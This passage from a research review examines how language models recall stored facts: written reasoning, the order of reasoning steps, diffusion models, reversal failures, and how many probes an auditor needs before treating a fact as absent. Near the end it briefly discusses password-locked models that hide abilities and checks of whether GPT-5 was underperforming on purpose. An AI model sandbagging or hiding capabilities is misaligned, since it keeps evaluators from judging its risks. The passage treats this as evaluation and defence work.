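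These results suggest that written reasoning makes a model draw more on the facts it needs. But the researchers chose neurons that made the right answer more likely, so amplifying them might push the model towards that answer without improving recall. The method also assumes that a fact depends on the same neurons in every context, which is doubtful because Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg found that most facts can take more than one path through the layers.

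### Better recall or more varied guesses

Calderon and colleagues tested whether reasoning helps only by producing more varied guesses. If a model gives the same wrong answer eight times without reasoning, more variety might produce two right answers in eight. The model would then be right at least once but still usually wrong.

Their measure separates these two kinds of success. If a model answers a question correctly k times out of n, they estimate the chance of at least m correct answers in another n attempts:

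P(at least m correct) = Σ C(n, j) · (k/n)^j · (1 − k/n)^(n−j), with j running from m to n

A question counts as a success at level m if the chance of at least m correct answers in a new set of attempts is above one half. If a model answers correctly in two of eight attempts, its chance of at least one correct answer in another eight is about 90 per cent, so the question counts at m = 1. Its chance of at least seven is about 0.04 per cent, so the question does not count at m = 7.

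For models trained to reason, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, reasoning increased the number of successes at every level. Varied guesses alone would not make a model right seven times out of eight. Calderon and colleagues had to prompt the larger Gemma 3 models to reason, and in these models reasoning increased successes at low levels but reduced them at high ones, as more varied guessing would. GPT-4.1, also prompted, improved modestly at both low and high levels. Training to reason may therefore matter more than writing more text, although these models differ in many other ways.

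Reasoning also helped much more when the model had encoded the fact. By reasoning, models trained to do so recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most about 20 per cent of the facts they had not encoded. The shares below come from each model's WikiProfile results.

| Model | Encoded, but not directly recalled: share recovered | Not encoded: share recovered |
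|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 17% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 58% | 16% |
| GPT-5-mini | 52% | 19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21% | 2% |

The comparison is more reliable for GPT-5-mini, which had not encoded about 360 facts, than for Gemini-3-Pro, which had not encoded only about 40. Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps models recall what they have stored. They acknowledge that inference could produce part of this pattern, because a model that has not encoded a fact may also lack the related facts needed to derive it. They prefer recall as the simpler explanation because their questions are single-hop.

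Reasoning helped most where recall without it was weakest. It narrowed GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions. It also helped Gemini-3-Pro more with rare facts, raising its recall of encoded facts by 20 percentage points for those from little-read pages and 11 for those from popular ones.

Reasoning could help a model answer a reverse question even if the reverse link was not in its weights. As with the multiple-choice questions, the model could find Oasis through a forward link, this time by writing down Manchester bands and recalling where each one started. WikiProfile would count the fact as encoded and recovered by reasoning whether the model used the forward link or a stored reverse link, so the result for reverse questions does not show that the reverse link was stored. Direct questions about rare facts do not have this problem, so they are better evidence that writing can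 help a model reach a link it has stored.

### Training a model to reason towards its own knowledge

Developers mostly train models to reason on mathematics and code, which may not teach them the best way to recall facts. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) added "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four models that reason by default. Recall improved by 0.8 percentage points on average. They report that the same words did not help with mathematics, and infer that the models already reason well there but not when recalling facts. This contrast holds for the three smaller models, but GPT-5.2's mathematics score rose by 1.2 points, slightly more than its recall scores did.

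They then trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on trivia questions with reinforcement learning. The model tried each question eight times, and training raised the probability of attempts that scored above the group's average. An exact answer earned 1 point and a longer response containing the answer earned half a point, with a small penalty for the wrong format. The reasoning was not rewarded. For comparison, they fine-tuned the original model on samples of its own reasoning that had led to right answers.

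| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned on its own successful reasoning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (used for training) | 60.1% | 63.8% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 26.0% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% |

The gain was largest on new questions from the dataset used for training, and it was not statistically significant on SimpleQA. The scores in the table allow for differences in wording. When an exact match was required, the TriviaQA score rose by 27 points, but much of that must come from the model learning to answer in the expected form.

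It is harder to tell whether the model learned to reason better. Its reasoning on TriviaQA grew only from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and Ma and Hewitt saw no consistent improvement in its content. Often the right answer appeared sooner. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model considered Rabindranath Tagore and then answered "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model wrote only "Answer: Rudyard Kipling."

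Training may therefore have improved the model's direct recall, and testing the trained model with reasoning switched off could show whether it did. But practice with trivia answers alone was not enough. When Ma and Hewitt fine-tuned the model on the same questions and answers without real reasoning, it scored about 26 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the original model when it answered immediately.

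On some questions the trained model did write more. When asked which country the Manuel M. Torres Dam is in, the original model answered South Africa. The trained model listed Mexico, Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia, then wrote that a plant with a similar name stood on the Grijalva River in Chiapas, and correctly answered Mexico.

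## Whether the order of the written steps changes the answer

The list of Nepal's kings helped Gemini-2.5-Flash because the first nine kings came before the answer. The same sentences in another order could lead to a different answer. An early mistake might affect everything that follows, and a fact written after the answer can't help the model reach it. Most experiments on order put everything the model needs in the prompt. Only those on false facts and memorised texts test recall from the weights.

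### When the reasoning contains a false fact

Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts that Gemini-2.5-Flash stated in its reasoning about questions that test stored knowledge. They sampled 100 responses per question and had the same model verify each fact separately, using web search. A hand check of 20 verdicts found no mistakes. They dropped responses that stated no facts or included one the checker could not settle, and divided the rest into those with only true facts and those with at least one false fact.

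| Dataset | Correct answers, only true facts | Correct answers, at least one false fact |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Difficulty alone could produce such a gap, because a hard question is likely to lead to both false facts and wrong answers, even if the false facts do no harm. The researchers therefore compared responses containing a false fact with responses containing only true ones within each question, using only questions with at least ten of each. They left out questions on which both kinds always succeeded or always failed. They plotted the success rate after a false fact against the success rate after only true ones, with one point per question, and fitted a line. If false facts made no difference, the slope should be 1. It was 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions. On a line through zero with a slope of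 0.84, a success rate of 50 per cent after only true facts would correspond to 42 per cent after a false one.

However, random error in the success rates can also produce a slope below 1. Suppose false facts had no effect, and the model's true success rate was 20 per cent on half of the questions and 80 per cent on the other half. If each rate on the horizontal axis came from ten responses, the expected slope would be about 0.85. With 50 responses, it would be about 0.97. How much of the measured effect is real therefore depends on how many responses with only true facts each question had.

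Even a real difference within a question would not prove that the false fact caused the wrong answer. A model might confuse two people with the same name at the start of its reasoning, and that confusion could cause both the false fact and the wrong answer. The comparison also ignores where the false fact appeared in the reasoning. If the model had already settled on an answer, that answer may have led it to state the false fact. A better test would insert a false statement at different points in otherwise identical reasoning and let the model finish.

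Whatever the cause, true facts might still help a system choose between responses. Gekhman and colleagues estimated how accurate a system would be if it kept only certain responses to each question.

| Responses kept | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Those that state facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Those that state only true facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

These averages count every question equally. By this measure, responses with only true facts were right 31.3 per cent of the time on SimpleQA-Verified, compared with 41.4 per cent when the researchers pooled all responses. The pooled figure is probably higher because easy questions produce more responses free of false facts, so difficulty probably explains much of the original gap. On the same dataset, about two thirds of the gain from selection came from stating any facts at all.

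This kind of selection also needs many responses and a search tool, and a system with a search tool could just look up the answer. Gekhman and colleagues suggest instead rewarding models for true intermediate facts during training.

### Answering before reasoning

A left-to-right model that gives its answer first is in effect answering without written reasoning. On questions about stored facts, answering first should therefore lower the model's score by about as much as reasoning raises it, which for Gemini-2.5-Flash was about seven to nine percentage points on SimpleQA-Verified.

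Answering before reasoning can reduce accuracy far more when the model has to calculate the answer. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 test problems for *Thinking Out of Order*. In each one, the model has to find a few numbers, given in sentences such as "The secret key X is 7", within about 1,000 tokens of irrelevant text and calculate a result such as (X + Y) × Z. Qwen2.5-7B, a left-to-right model, scored 91.8 per cent when it reasoned first and 29.4 per cent when it answered first.

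Diffusion models can avoid some of this loss. They fill in a response over many steps, usually keeping the tokens they are most confident about, so they can settle the reasoning first even when it appears after the answer. LLaDA-8B scored 69.0 per cent with the reasoning first and 57.3 per cent with the answer first. On average, it fixed the answer to X + Y + Z after 10 of 256 steps and the answer to (X − Y × Z) × W after 203. Even with the long delay, LLaDA solved only one of the 109 hardest problems.

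Flexible order accounts for only about 10 of the 28 points by which LLaDA beat Qwen on answer-first problems. When Yu and colleagues made LLaDA fill the blanks from left to right, it still scored 47.2 per cent with the answer first. Training also seems to matter. Dream-7B, a diffusion model adapted from a left-to-right one, lost about 46 per cent of its accuracy on grade-school mathematics when it had to answer first, while LLaDA lost at most 4 per cent.

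The same freedom can cause the opposite problem, in which the model fills in the answer first even though it appears last. In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) gave LLaDA-8B competition mathematics problems with room for 512 tokens. In 73.9 per cent of responses, it filled in the answer before it had filled in half of the reasoning printed above it. Accuracy rose from 27.5 to 35.6 per cent when the researchers let it fill in only tokens near the leftmost remaining blank. On easier problems, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt increased the share of responses with an early answer from 15.9 to 24.5 per cent, and accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points.

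Yeom and colleagues tested whether the timing of the answer itself mattered. They turned 640 arithmetic problems into four-option questions and reserved a position for the answer's letter. In one condition, they prevented the model from filling that position until about halfway through generation. In another, they instead delayed one reasoning token that the model would otherwise have fixed at about the same time as the answer.

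| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

This is good evidence that fixing an answer too early can cause mistakes, at least when the answer has a reserved position. That format makes the problem worse than usual, since Dream fixed its answer less than 1 per cent of the way through, compared with 42 per cent in its ordinary responses to the competition problems.

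However, delaying the answer does not always improve it. Restricting the order raised LLaDA-8B's accuracy by 9.3 points with room for 256 tokens, but by only 0.4 points with room for 1,024. The restriction made no measurable difference to writing code.

These diffusion experiments all supply the necessary information in the prompt. The closest evidence on stored facts comes from tests that vary the direction of the question. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, a diffusion model recalled memorised facts about people about 4 per cent better in reverse on average, unlike the study's left-to-right models.

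Reasoning before answering can also make a model less accurate. Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, showed models a photograph from the Arab world with three plausible statements, only one of them true. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to answer before explaining rather than after, its error rate on 500 items fell from 9.2 to 5.0 per cent. The switch changed 39 answers, correcting 29 and making eight correct answers wrong. A smaller version's error rate fell from 14.2 to 8.2 per cent.

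Hoque and Hossain suspect that writing about a false but plausible statement makes the model more likely to choose it, which would be another case of an early mistake carrying forward. They did not test this directly. Some reasoning-first responses may also have reached the length limit before giving an answer. This happened in 3.2 per cent of those from InternVL2-8B, the only model for which the researchers kept the full text. Without them, its error rate was 9.3 per cent with the reasoning first and 8.4 per cent with the answer first, a much smaller difference than Qwen's.

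The photograph supplies most of the evidence in this task, so the result may not apply to recall. The result does show that the better order depends on the task. Qwen2.5-7B needed written steps to do arithmetic, but a model may recognise what is in a picture without them.

### The order of the premises

Research on premise order also concerns material in the prompt. In 2024, Chen and colleagues studied how premise order affects reasoning in language models. Hou and Tang note in *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) that Chen and colleagues predicted models would do best when the premises followed the order of a proof.

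In *The Curse of Verbalization* (2026), Zhou, Zou and colleagues noticed that models had great difficulty with programs in obscure programming languages when the instructions ran in a different order from how they were written. They then rearranged mathematics problems so that each piece of information appeared when the solver would need it, which consistently improved the results of state-of-the-art models.

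Zhou and colleagues suggest that models learn from human text to process information in the order they receive it. To separate this habit from mathematical knowledge, they wrote problems with nonsense terms and measured how flexibly twelve models could depart from the given order. This flexibility correlated strongly (0.87) with the models' positions on LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes. The correlation fits their explanation, but could also arise because more capable models do better on most tests.

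Some kinds of order matter much more than others. Hou and Tang used logic puzzles with several correct solutions, in which five entities each take a different value and the prompt rules out certain pairs ("E1 is not in V2"). Reversing the order in which the prompt introduced the values shifted answers towards the solution they had predicted by 38 to 42 points, compared with only 4 to 7 points for reversing the order of the exclusions for each entity. A search that tries values in the order given and stops at the first complete solution would also depend more on the order of the values, because it has to check every exclusion wherever it appears.

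Presentation can therefore change which correct answer a model gives without making the model less accurate. When Hou and Tang randomised the presentation of these puzzles, the share of valid answers changed by less than 3 percentage points.

### Reciting a memorised text from the start

The order of writing makes a very large difference when a model recalls memorised text, which is a direct test of stored knowledge. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Memorization*, fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to memorise Wikipedia passages. Given a title, the model could recite 85 per cent of the passages exactly. The researchers then asked it for a single numbered sentence from a passage. The table shows how often it reproduced that sentence exactly.

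| Condition | Exact sentence |
|---|---|
| Asked directly | 34.5% |
| Asked directly, after training on extra copies of each passage | 23.5% |
| Asked directly, after training on versions with each sentence moved to the front | 100% |
| Recites the whole passage first | 98.5% |
| Has the passage in the prompt | 97.0% |

When asked directly, the model mostly succeeded on first sentences. It had stored the later ones too, but the title let it recall only the beginning of the passage. This supports the second view. Shuffling the sentences in training gave the model other places to start recalling the passage, much as shuffled biographies had made people's details easier to extract.

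Reciting first also helped the model answer questions about the passages, raising its score from 26.7 to 59.7 per cent. When the researchers gave it the title of the wrong passage, reciting lowered its score from 20.7 to 16.0 per cent. The researchers chose the misleading title themselves, so this is better evidence of causation than the comparison of true and false facts in Gemini's reasoning, although the recited text was irrelevant rather than false.

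Reciting can also get around the reversal curse. *RECALL* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 could give the next line of the US national anthem but not the previous one. Several other leading models of the time also failed, even when asked to reason step by step. But when GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B were first asked for the lines surrounding the given line, and then asked which one came before it, they found the previous line every time across a collection of famous poems, speeches and nursery rhymes. The models had stored the lines in order, so once they had written them out, they could look back at the one before.

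Nwadike and colleagues think repeated phrases help a model return to an earlier part of a text. For example, the Wikipedia article on the US national anthem uses the phrase "Star-Spangled Banner" 73 times. Once a model has written the phrase, it can continue with the words that followed any earlier use of the phrase.

They showed this with a two-layer network trained on sequences such as 79, 155, 264, 79. Starting from 264, the network produced 79 and then 155, so it reached a number that comes before 264 by moving only forwards. If 79 had several possible continuations, the network produced each about equally often. The method failed when another training sequence contained "264, 79" followed by a different number, because the network then produced that number. The researchers did not show that large models rely on repeated phrases when they recite the anthem. The models may instead have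 started again from a line they could reach.

Reversing a long sequence is hard for models even when they don't have to recall it from training. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) gave models random digits to repeat. Most could repeat more than 50 in the order given but only 11 to 20 backwards, whereas people typically manage about seven forwards and five backwards. A model that can't recite a long memorised text backwards may therefore have stored the text correctly but failed to reverse it.

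### When the answer becomes fixed

Hou and Tang used their logic puzzles to measure how far into the reasoning the answer becomes largely settled. For each of 24 puzzles per model, they took one complete response, cut its reasoning at every tenth of its length, and sampled 16 new continuations from each cut. They define commitment as the share of continuations that reach the original answer. The table shows how far through the reasoning the median commitment first reached 90 per cent.

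| Model | Puzzles with four solutions | Puzzles with six solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 50% | 70% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40% | 70% |

The models already favour some solutions before they start reasoning. Judging by how Qwen3-1.7B's answers were spread, two responses to the same six-solution puzzle would agree roughly 40 per cent of the time. Still, the answer usually stayed undecided for much of the reasoning. The written steps also seem to have been necessary, because the share of valid answers fell by 57 to 86 percentage points when the models had to answer immediately. However, that test also allowed them very little text.

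Commitment jumped when a response first tried a value that the clues did not require, as in "Suppose E4 = V2". It rose by 44 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 18 for Olmo and 11 for gpt-oss-20b between the cuts on either side of that step. This analysis was exploratory and covered few puzzles, but it suggests that order matters most where the model makes a free choice.

An experiment with Olmo shows that earlier text can cause such a shift. Hou and Tang left an answer Olmo gave less often in the conversation and asked the question again, and the share of responses giving that answer rose by 33 percentage points. But when they added a clue that allowed only a different answer, Olmo reached it about as often as before. The earlier text had changed which answer Olmo tended to give, but not its ability to reach the others.

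The same cutting method could help show whether false statements cause wrong answers in recall. Researchers could cut a response just before and just after a false statement and sample continuations from both points. If wrong answers were much more common after the statement, the statement probably contributed to the mistake. If they were equally common before it, the model had gone wrong earlier.

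## How many ways a question must be asked before a fact counts as absent

Suppose an auditor wants to find out whether a model has learned a private person's address or a step in making a weapon. A right answer that isn't a lucky guess shows that at least one way of asking reaches the fact, while a failure shows only that this way of asking didn't. How strongly a failure suggests that the fact is absent depends on how likely it was, before the test, that the model had learned it, and on how often questions phrased the same way fail for facts the model has learned.

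### What one failure is worth

Let E be the chance, before asking, that the model has encoded the fact, and let m be the share of encoded facts that the question misses. If the question always fails for facts the model has not encoded, Bayes' rule gives

P(encoded | failure) = E · m / (E · m + 1 − E).

Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 had encoded 95.3 to 95.9 per cent of the facts in WikiProfile, depending on how they treated answers the grader could not score. Without written reasoning, it passed the reverse questions for 74 per cent of the encoded facts. At these rates, out of 1,000 facts, it would have encoded about 960 and failed the reverse questions for about 250 of those. It would also fail for the 40 facts it had not encoded, so about 250 of the 290 facts it failed on, or 86 per cent, would be encoded.

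When the model was allowed to reason, the share of encoded facts it could recall rose to 93 per cent. A fact counts as recalled if the model passed either with or without reasoning, so the last column below applies only when both attempts fail.

| Chance of encoding before asking | After failing without reasoning | After failing with and without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 86% | 63% |
| 50% | 21% | 6.5% |

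After the same failure, the fact is probably present in the first row but probably absent in the second. An auditor asking about a Wikipedia article should start near the first row, while one asking about a report that may not have been in the training data might start near the second.

The WikiProfile results also give these shares directly. In the next table, a model fails on a fact unless it passes all four recall questions.

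| Model | Encoded, all facts | Encoded, among facts failed without reasoning | Encoded, among facts failed both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98% | 93% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 88% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76% | 63% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43% | 36% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14% | 14% | 13% |

Gemma 3 1B fails nearly every question, whether or not it has encoded the fact, so its failures are almost no evidence that a fact is absent. An auditor who concluded that the model lacked a fact would still usually be right.

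Failures on popular facts are less common than failures on rare ones, but they are even weaker evidence of absence. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5 per cent of facts from the most-viewed pages and could directly recall 84.6 per cent of those it had encoded. For the least-viewed pages, the figures were 94.5 and 63.3 per cent. By the same formula, if the model fails to recall a popular fact, there is still a 97 per cent chance that the fact is encoded, compared with 86 per cent for a rare fact.

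### What the calculation assumes

Without reasoning, the assumption that a model always fails questions about facts it has not encoded is nearly true. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of the facts passed all four questions without being encoded. With reasoning, GPT-5 recovered about 17 per cent of the facts it had not encoded, perhaps by inferring them. Using that rate in the formula raises the figure from 63 to 67 per cent, so it barely changes what a failure means. It matters more for interpreting successes, because some right answers come from inference or a good guess.

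The Wikipedia rates are less safe to carry over. In another domain, both the starting chance and the miss rate could be very different.

A model fails a WikiProfile question if it answers correctly in half or fewer of eight attempts. A model that gave the right answer three times would therefore fail, yet an auditor who saw those answers would have good reason to think it knew the fact. The chance that the model has encoded the fact should be lower than 86 per cent if every attempt is wrong, but it could be higher if the auditor asked only once and got a wrong answer.

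The 86 per cent is the chance that the model has encoded the fact, not the chance that its weights contain the reverse link. The calculation also assumes that the model tried to answer, so an auditor should record refusals separately.

### Why repeating a question adds little

A model may fail to state a fact it has encoded because it sampled a wrong answer, or because the question does not lead to the fact. Repeating the question helps only with the first problem. Suppose a question can never reach a quarter of the encoded facts, and the model answers correctly 80 per cent of the time for the rest. One attempt misses 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 40 per cent of encoded facts, and ten attempts still miss 25 per cent. Treating the attempts as independent would put the share missed after ten attempts at 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01 per cent. If the chance that the model has encoded a fact is 50 per cent at the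 start, ten failures should lower it to 20 per cent, but assuming independence would lower it to about 0.01 per cent.

A few repeats are still worthwhile. A model with a 10 per cent chance of answering correctly will fail eight times in a row 43 per cent of the time. Calderon and colleagues settled on eight attempts because the overall share of facts passed was then stable to within half a percentage point, but the result for any one fact is less precise. After eight wrong answers, the model's success rate on that fact could be as high as 31 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. After 100 wrong answers, the upper limit is 3 per cent. Gekhman and colleagues found that a model could fail to reach an answer in 100 attempts without reasoning and still reach it with reasoning.

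Asking about a fact in both directions is a better test than repeating the same question, but the two results are not independent either. Without reasoning, GPT-5 failed the direct questions for 17 per cent of its encoded facts, the reverse questions for 26 per cent, and at least one of the two for about 35 per cent. It must therefore have failed both for about 17 + 26 − 35 = 8 per cent, nearly twice the 4.4 per cent that independence would predict. If the probability that the model has encoded a fact starts at 96 per cent, failures in both directions lower it to about 65 per cent, rather than the 51 per cent that independence would suggest.

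The value of paraphrases is harder to judge, because the finding that wording made no significant difference on WikiProfile concerns overall performance. Two wordings could reach the same number of facts but different ones, and asking both ways would then still help. Small models can depend on wording, as the missing capitals showed.

### Changes that open another route, and how to control them

The most useful changes to a question give the model a different starting point or more context. Either kind can also let the model answer correctly without using the link the auditor meant to test.

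| Change | What it may reach | How it may mislead | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the direction | A link that exists only one way | An extra clue may identify the answer | Ask with the clue alone |
| Supply text like the source | A fact the model can recite but not give in answer to a question | The text may imply the answer | Give the text to a model trained before the fact existed |
| Allow written reasoning | A fact the bare question does not reach | The model may infer or guess | Ask about facts it cannot have learned |
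| State related facts first | A fact that needs a cue | The cue may name the answer or narrow the choices | Remove facts that disclose it, and add unrelated text of equal length as a comparison |
| List possible answers | A link that starts from the answer | The model may guess, or look up each option | Compare with invented facts, and with the options hidden |
| Take more samples | A right answer with a low probability | One answer may be lucky | Take as many samples for facts it cannot have learned |

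Leaks are common enough to need checking in advance. Calderon and colleagues discarded 31.5 per cent of their remaining facts after testing whether the direct and reverse questions formed valid, non-trivial pairs. For the question about *There's Still Tomorrow*, the control question would name the director but leave out the festival. If the model still names the film, its answer to the full question doesn't show whether it knows about the premiere.

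A cue can also prompt a guess without containing the answer. Suppose an auditor writes a few sentences about Manchester bands of the early 1990s, then asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. "Oasis" is a natural guess because it is the most famous band that fits. The auditor could repeat the question with an invented Manchester club. If the model again answers "Oasis", its first answer was probably also a guess based on the cue.

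Repeating a multiple-choice question can exaggerate a model's success as well as its failure. With four options and eight attempts, a model that guesses at random each time has only a 2.7 per cent chance of getting more than half right. But a model with a fixed preference, perhaps for the most famous name, would choose the same option every time. If the right answer is equally likely to be any of the four, this model has a 25 per cent chance of a perfect score.

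The auditor's replies can leak information too. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, allowed models up to 999 submissions per attempt. Models were told whether each answer was correct in one condition and saw only "Your answer has been saved" in the other. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, feedback was one of the things that helped most. Giving feedback is reasonable when the aim is to see how far a model can get by searching, but it makes a poor test of stored knowledge, because a model that doesn't know which of ten plausible answers is right can find it by eliminating the others.

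### Counting misses instead of questions

No fixed number of questions can establish that a fact is absent. The strength of the evidence depends on the share of encoded facts that the whole set of questions misses. If a fact has a 96 per cent chance of being encoded before any questions are asked, failure on all of them lowers that chance to 5 per cent only if the set misses no more than about one encoded fact in 450. If the chance starts at 50 per cent, the set can miss up to one in 19. GPT-5 misses about one in 13 when asked in both directions, which is too many in either case.

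An auditor can estimate the miss rate by asking the model the same questions about control facts it is known to have encoded. These should resemble the target fact in subject, popularity and form. If the questions recover all 56 of 56 control facts, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that they miss no more than one encoded fact in 19. The same confidence in a miss rate below one in 450 would require recovering all of about 1,400 control facts. Showing that a frontier model lacks a fact from Wikipedia therefore takes many more control facts than showing that it lacks a fact it had an even chance of learning.

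A second group of controls should be facts the model cannot know, such as invented facts or events after its training ended. These show how often the method gets a right answer through leakage or luck. Invented facts need plausible answers, because a nonsense name might be harder to guess than the name of a real band.

Control facts may make the measured miss rate too low, because an auditor can only select facts that the model has already produced, for example when completing the source text. This excludes facts that no known prompt can reach. With an open model, an auditor could avoid this problem by training it on invented facts in a known order and then trying to recover them. However, facts added by fine-tuning may be easier or harder to reach than those learned in pretraining.

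METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests a similar check on the evaluator's methods. It recommends first applying the whole procedure to a reference model whose abilities are roughly known. It also suggests testing the procedure on a "password-locked" model, which has been trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the evaluator cannot uncover a known ability, a negative result on another model is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability being tested.

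### What evaluators recommend

Elicitation is evaluators' term for drawing out a model's abilities. Most of their guidance is about agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks, but the problem of interpreting failure is the same.

METR's guidelines sort failures into three groups. Spurious failures, caused by things such as refusals, bad formatting or software bugs, have a simple fix that would work on almost any task. Real failures have no obvious fix. Trade-offs have an easy fix for the task at hand that might cause trouble elsewhere. METR advises evaluators to fix every spurious failure, try in good faith to fix the others using practice tasks, and then leave any remaining real failures unfixed in the test. It also recommends a written explanation of why each unsuccessful run failed. METR called these recommendations informed guesses because it had not yet carried out a full evaluation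 this way.

When a model lacks a key fact specific to one task, METR counts that as a real failure, because no general addition to the prompt would supply the fact. But a model that seems to lack the fact may have encoded it and need a different question to recall it. An auditor should therefore ask in other ways before classifying the failure as real.

In November 2025, METR put much of this into practice with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated that the model could complete software tasks that take a person 2 hours 42 minutes about half the time. The researchers read many failed runs from an earlier version of the model and found that some tasks were broken or ambiguous. Removing seven of them raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. They warned that this procedure is highly biased, because they examined only failures and a faulty task can also let a model succeed when it shouldn't.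 They also tried other software for running the agent, and OpenAI assured them that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically.

AISI has focused on how much computation a test allows. According to its *More compute, more capability*, a score is only a lower bound if performance is still rising when the test stops. In AISI's set of short cybersecurity challenges, the model solved about 8 per cent of tasks only when it had at least 10 million tokens. AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets", beyond which a larger budget no longer lets the model solve harder tasks. The equivalent for recall would be to add new kinds of question until they stop recovering more control facts.

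McFadyen and colleagues point out that a curve may level off because of a real limit or because the test gives the model no good way to use more computation. Longer attempts may also help less with facts than with programming, where an agent can run its code and correct mistakes. AISI found that every model levelled off within the usual budget on HealthBench, a set of medical questions answered without tools. Spreading computation across separate attempts worked best on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, the closest of these tests to ordinary factual questions.

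AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* recommends that researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study, prevent test data from leaking, and report both the techniques that helped and those that did not. They should also try every prompting method that might improve performance, including written reasoning. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to match the abilities of people who might misuse the model.

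Even careful elicitation cannot by itself prove that a model lacks a fact. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* examines the assumptions needed to infer a limit on what a model can do from a failed attempt, and calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question".

### One right answer or every right answer

Under the WikiProfile rule, a model knows a fact only if it passes every recall question. This is a sensible standard for a company that wants a model to answer its customers' questions, because customers will not know which wording works. A model that can name the band from the club only after several failures is not much use to them, and counting one success in twenty as knowledge would make the model look far more reliable than it would be for them.

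For a dangerous fact, averaging one useful answer with 19 failures would understate the risk, because a person trying to misuse the model can ask as many times as they like and needs only one useful answer. AISI says avoiding this kind of underestimate is a key priority, since skilled users may find abilities that a simple test misses.

Accepting a single correct answer as evidence that a model has a fact makes luck a bigger problem. If each of 20 different questions has a 2 per cent chance of producing the right answer by guesswork, at least one will produce it about a third of the time. METR saw a similar effect when it constructed a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent on each task. The agent's estimated task length was about 10 hours, several times that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but METR considered the estimate heavily biased upwards because choosing the best agent for each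 task favours lucky results. An auditor who finds one success should therefore repeat the successful question, with fresh samples and matched controls, before concluding that the model has the fact.

It also matters whether a user could recognise the answer. A right address among 99 wrong ones may be harmless to its owner if nobody can tell which is right, but dangerous if someone can check each one. Treating one success as enough to count a fact as present is therefore most convincing when answers are easy to check. An auditor can report both how often each route works and whether any does, since which result matters depends on how the model is used.

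### Written reasoning as evidence

An auditor can see from written reasoning which facts a model produced and in what order. If a model writes that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk and then answers "Oasis", it has stated the forward fact. But the text need not show how the network found the answer, as the question about Mary Engle Pennington's award showed. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* suggests treating such text as a scratchpad that helps with memory and planning rather than as a full account of the model's thinking. Recalling a single fact may require little of that help, so a fact's absence from the scratchpad is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Reasoning can still help explain a failure if it reveals a refusal or a misread question. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped establish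 that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, however, METR called its evidence on this point weak. To find out whether a written fact mattered to the answer, an auditor would have to remove or change it and let the model answer again.

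## Whether reading, editing or deleting facts inside the model escapes the problem

The order of a question could still matter even when an auditor has a model's weights. Researchers can read the vectors inside a network, rewrite a fact in its weights, or train the network to lose a fact, but each of these methods starts from a prompt, and researchers check the results with more prompts.

### Scoring answers from internal vectors

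Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether models hold more facts than they can state. They measure knowledge of a question by taking every pair of a correct answer and a plausible wrong one:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

K depends on where the scores come from. External scores use only the probabilities a model outputs, such as the probability that it generates an answer or that it calls the answer correct when asked to judge it. Internal scores can also use the network's vectors. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher average K than every external score and the difference is statistically significant.

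The internal score came from a probe, a linear classifier that judged whether a candidate answer was correct. Its input was the vector from one layer of the model when given the question followed by the answer. The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 questions that the model could answer, each paired with the right answer and a wrong one the model had also produced. They kept these facts out of the test.

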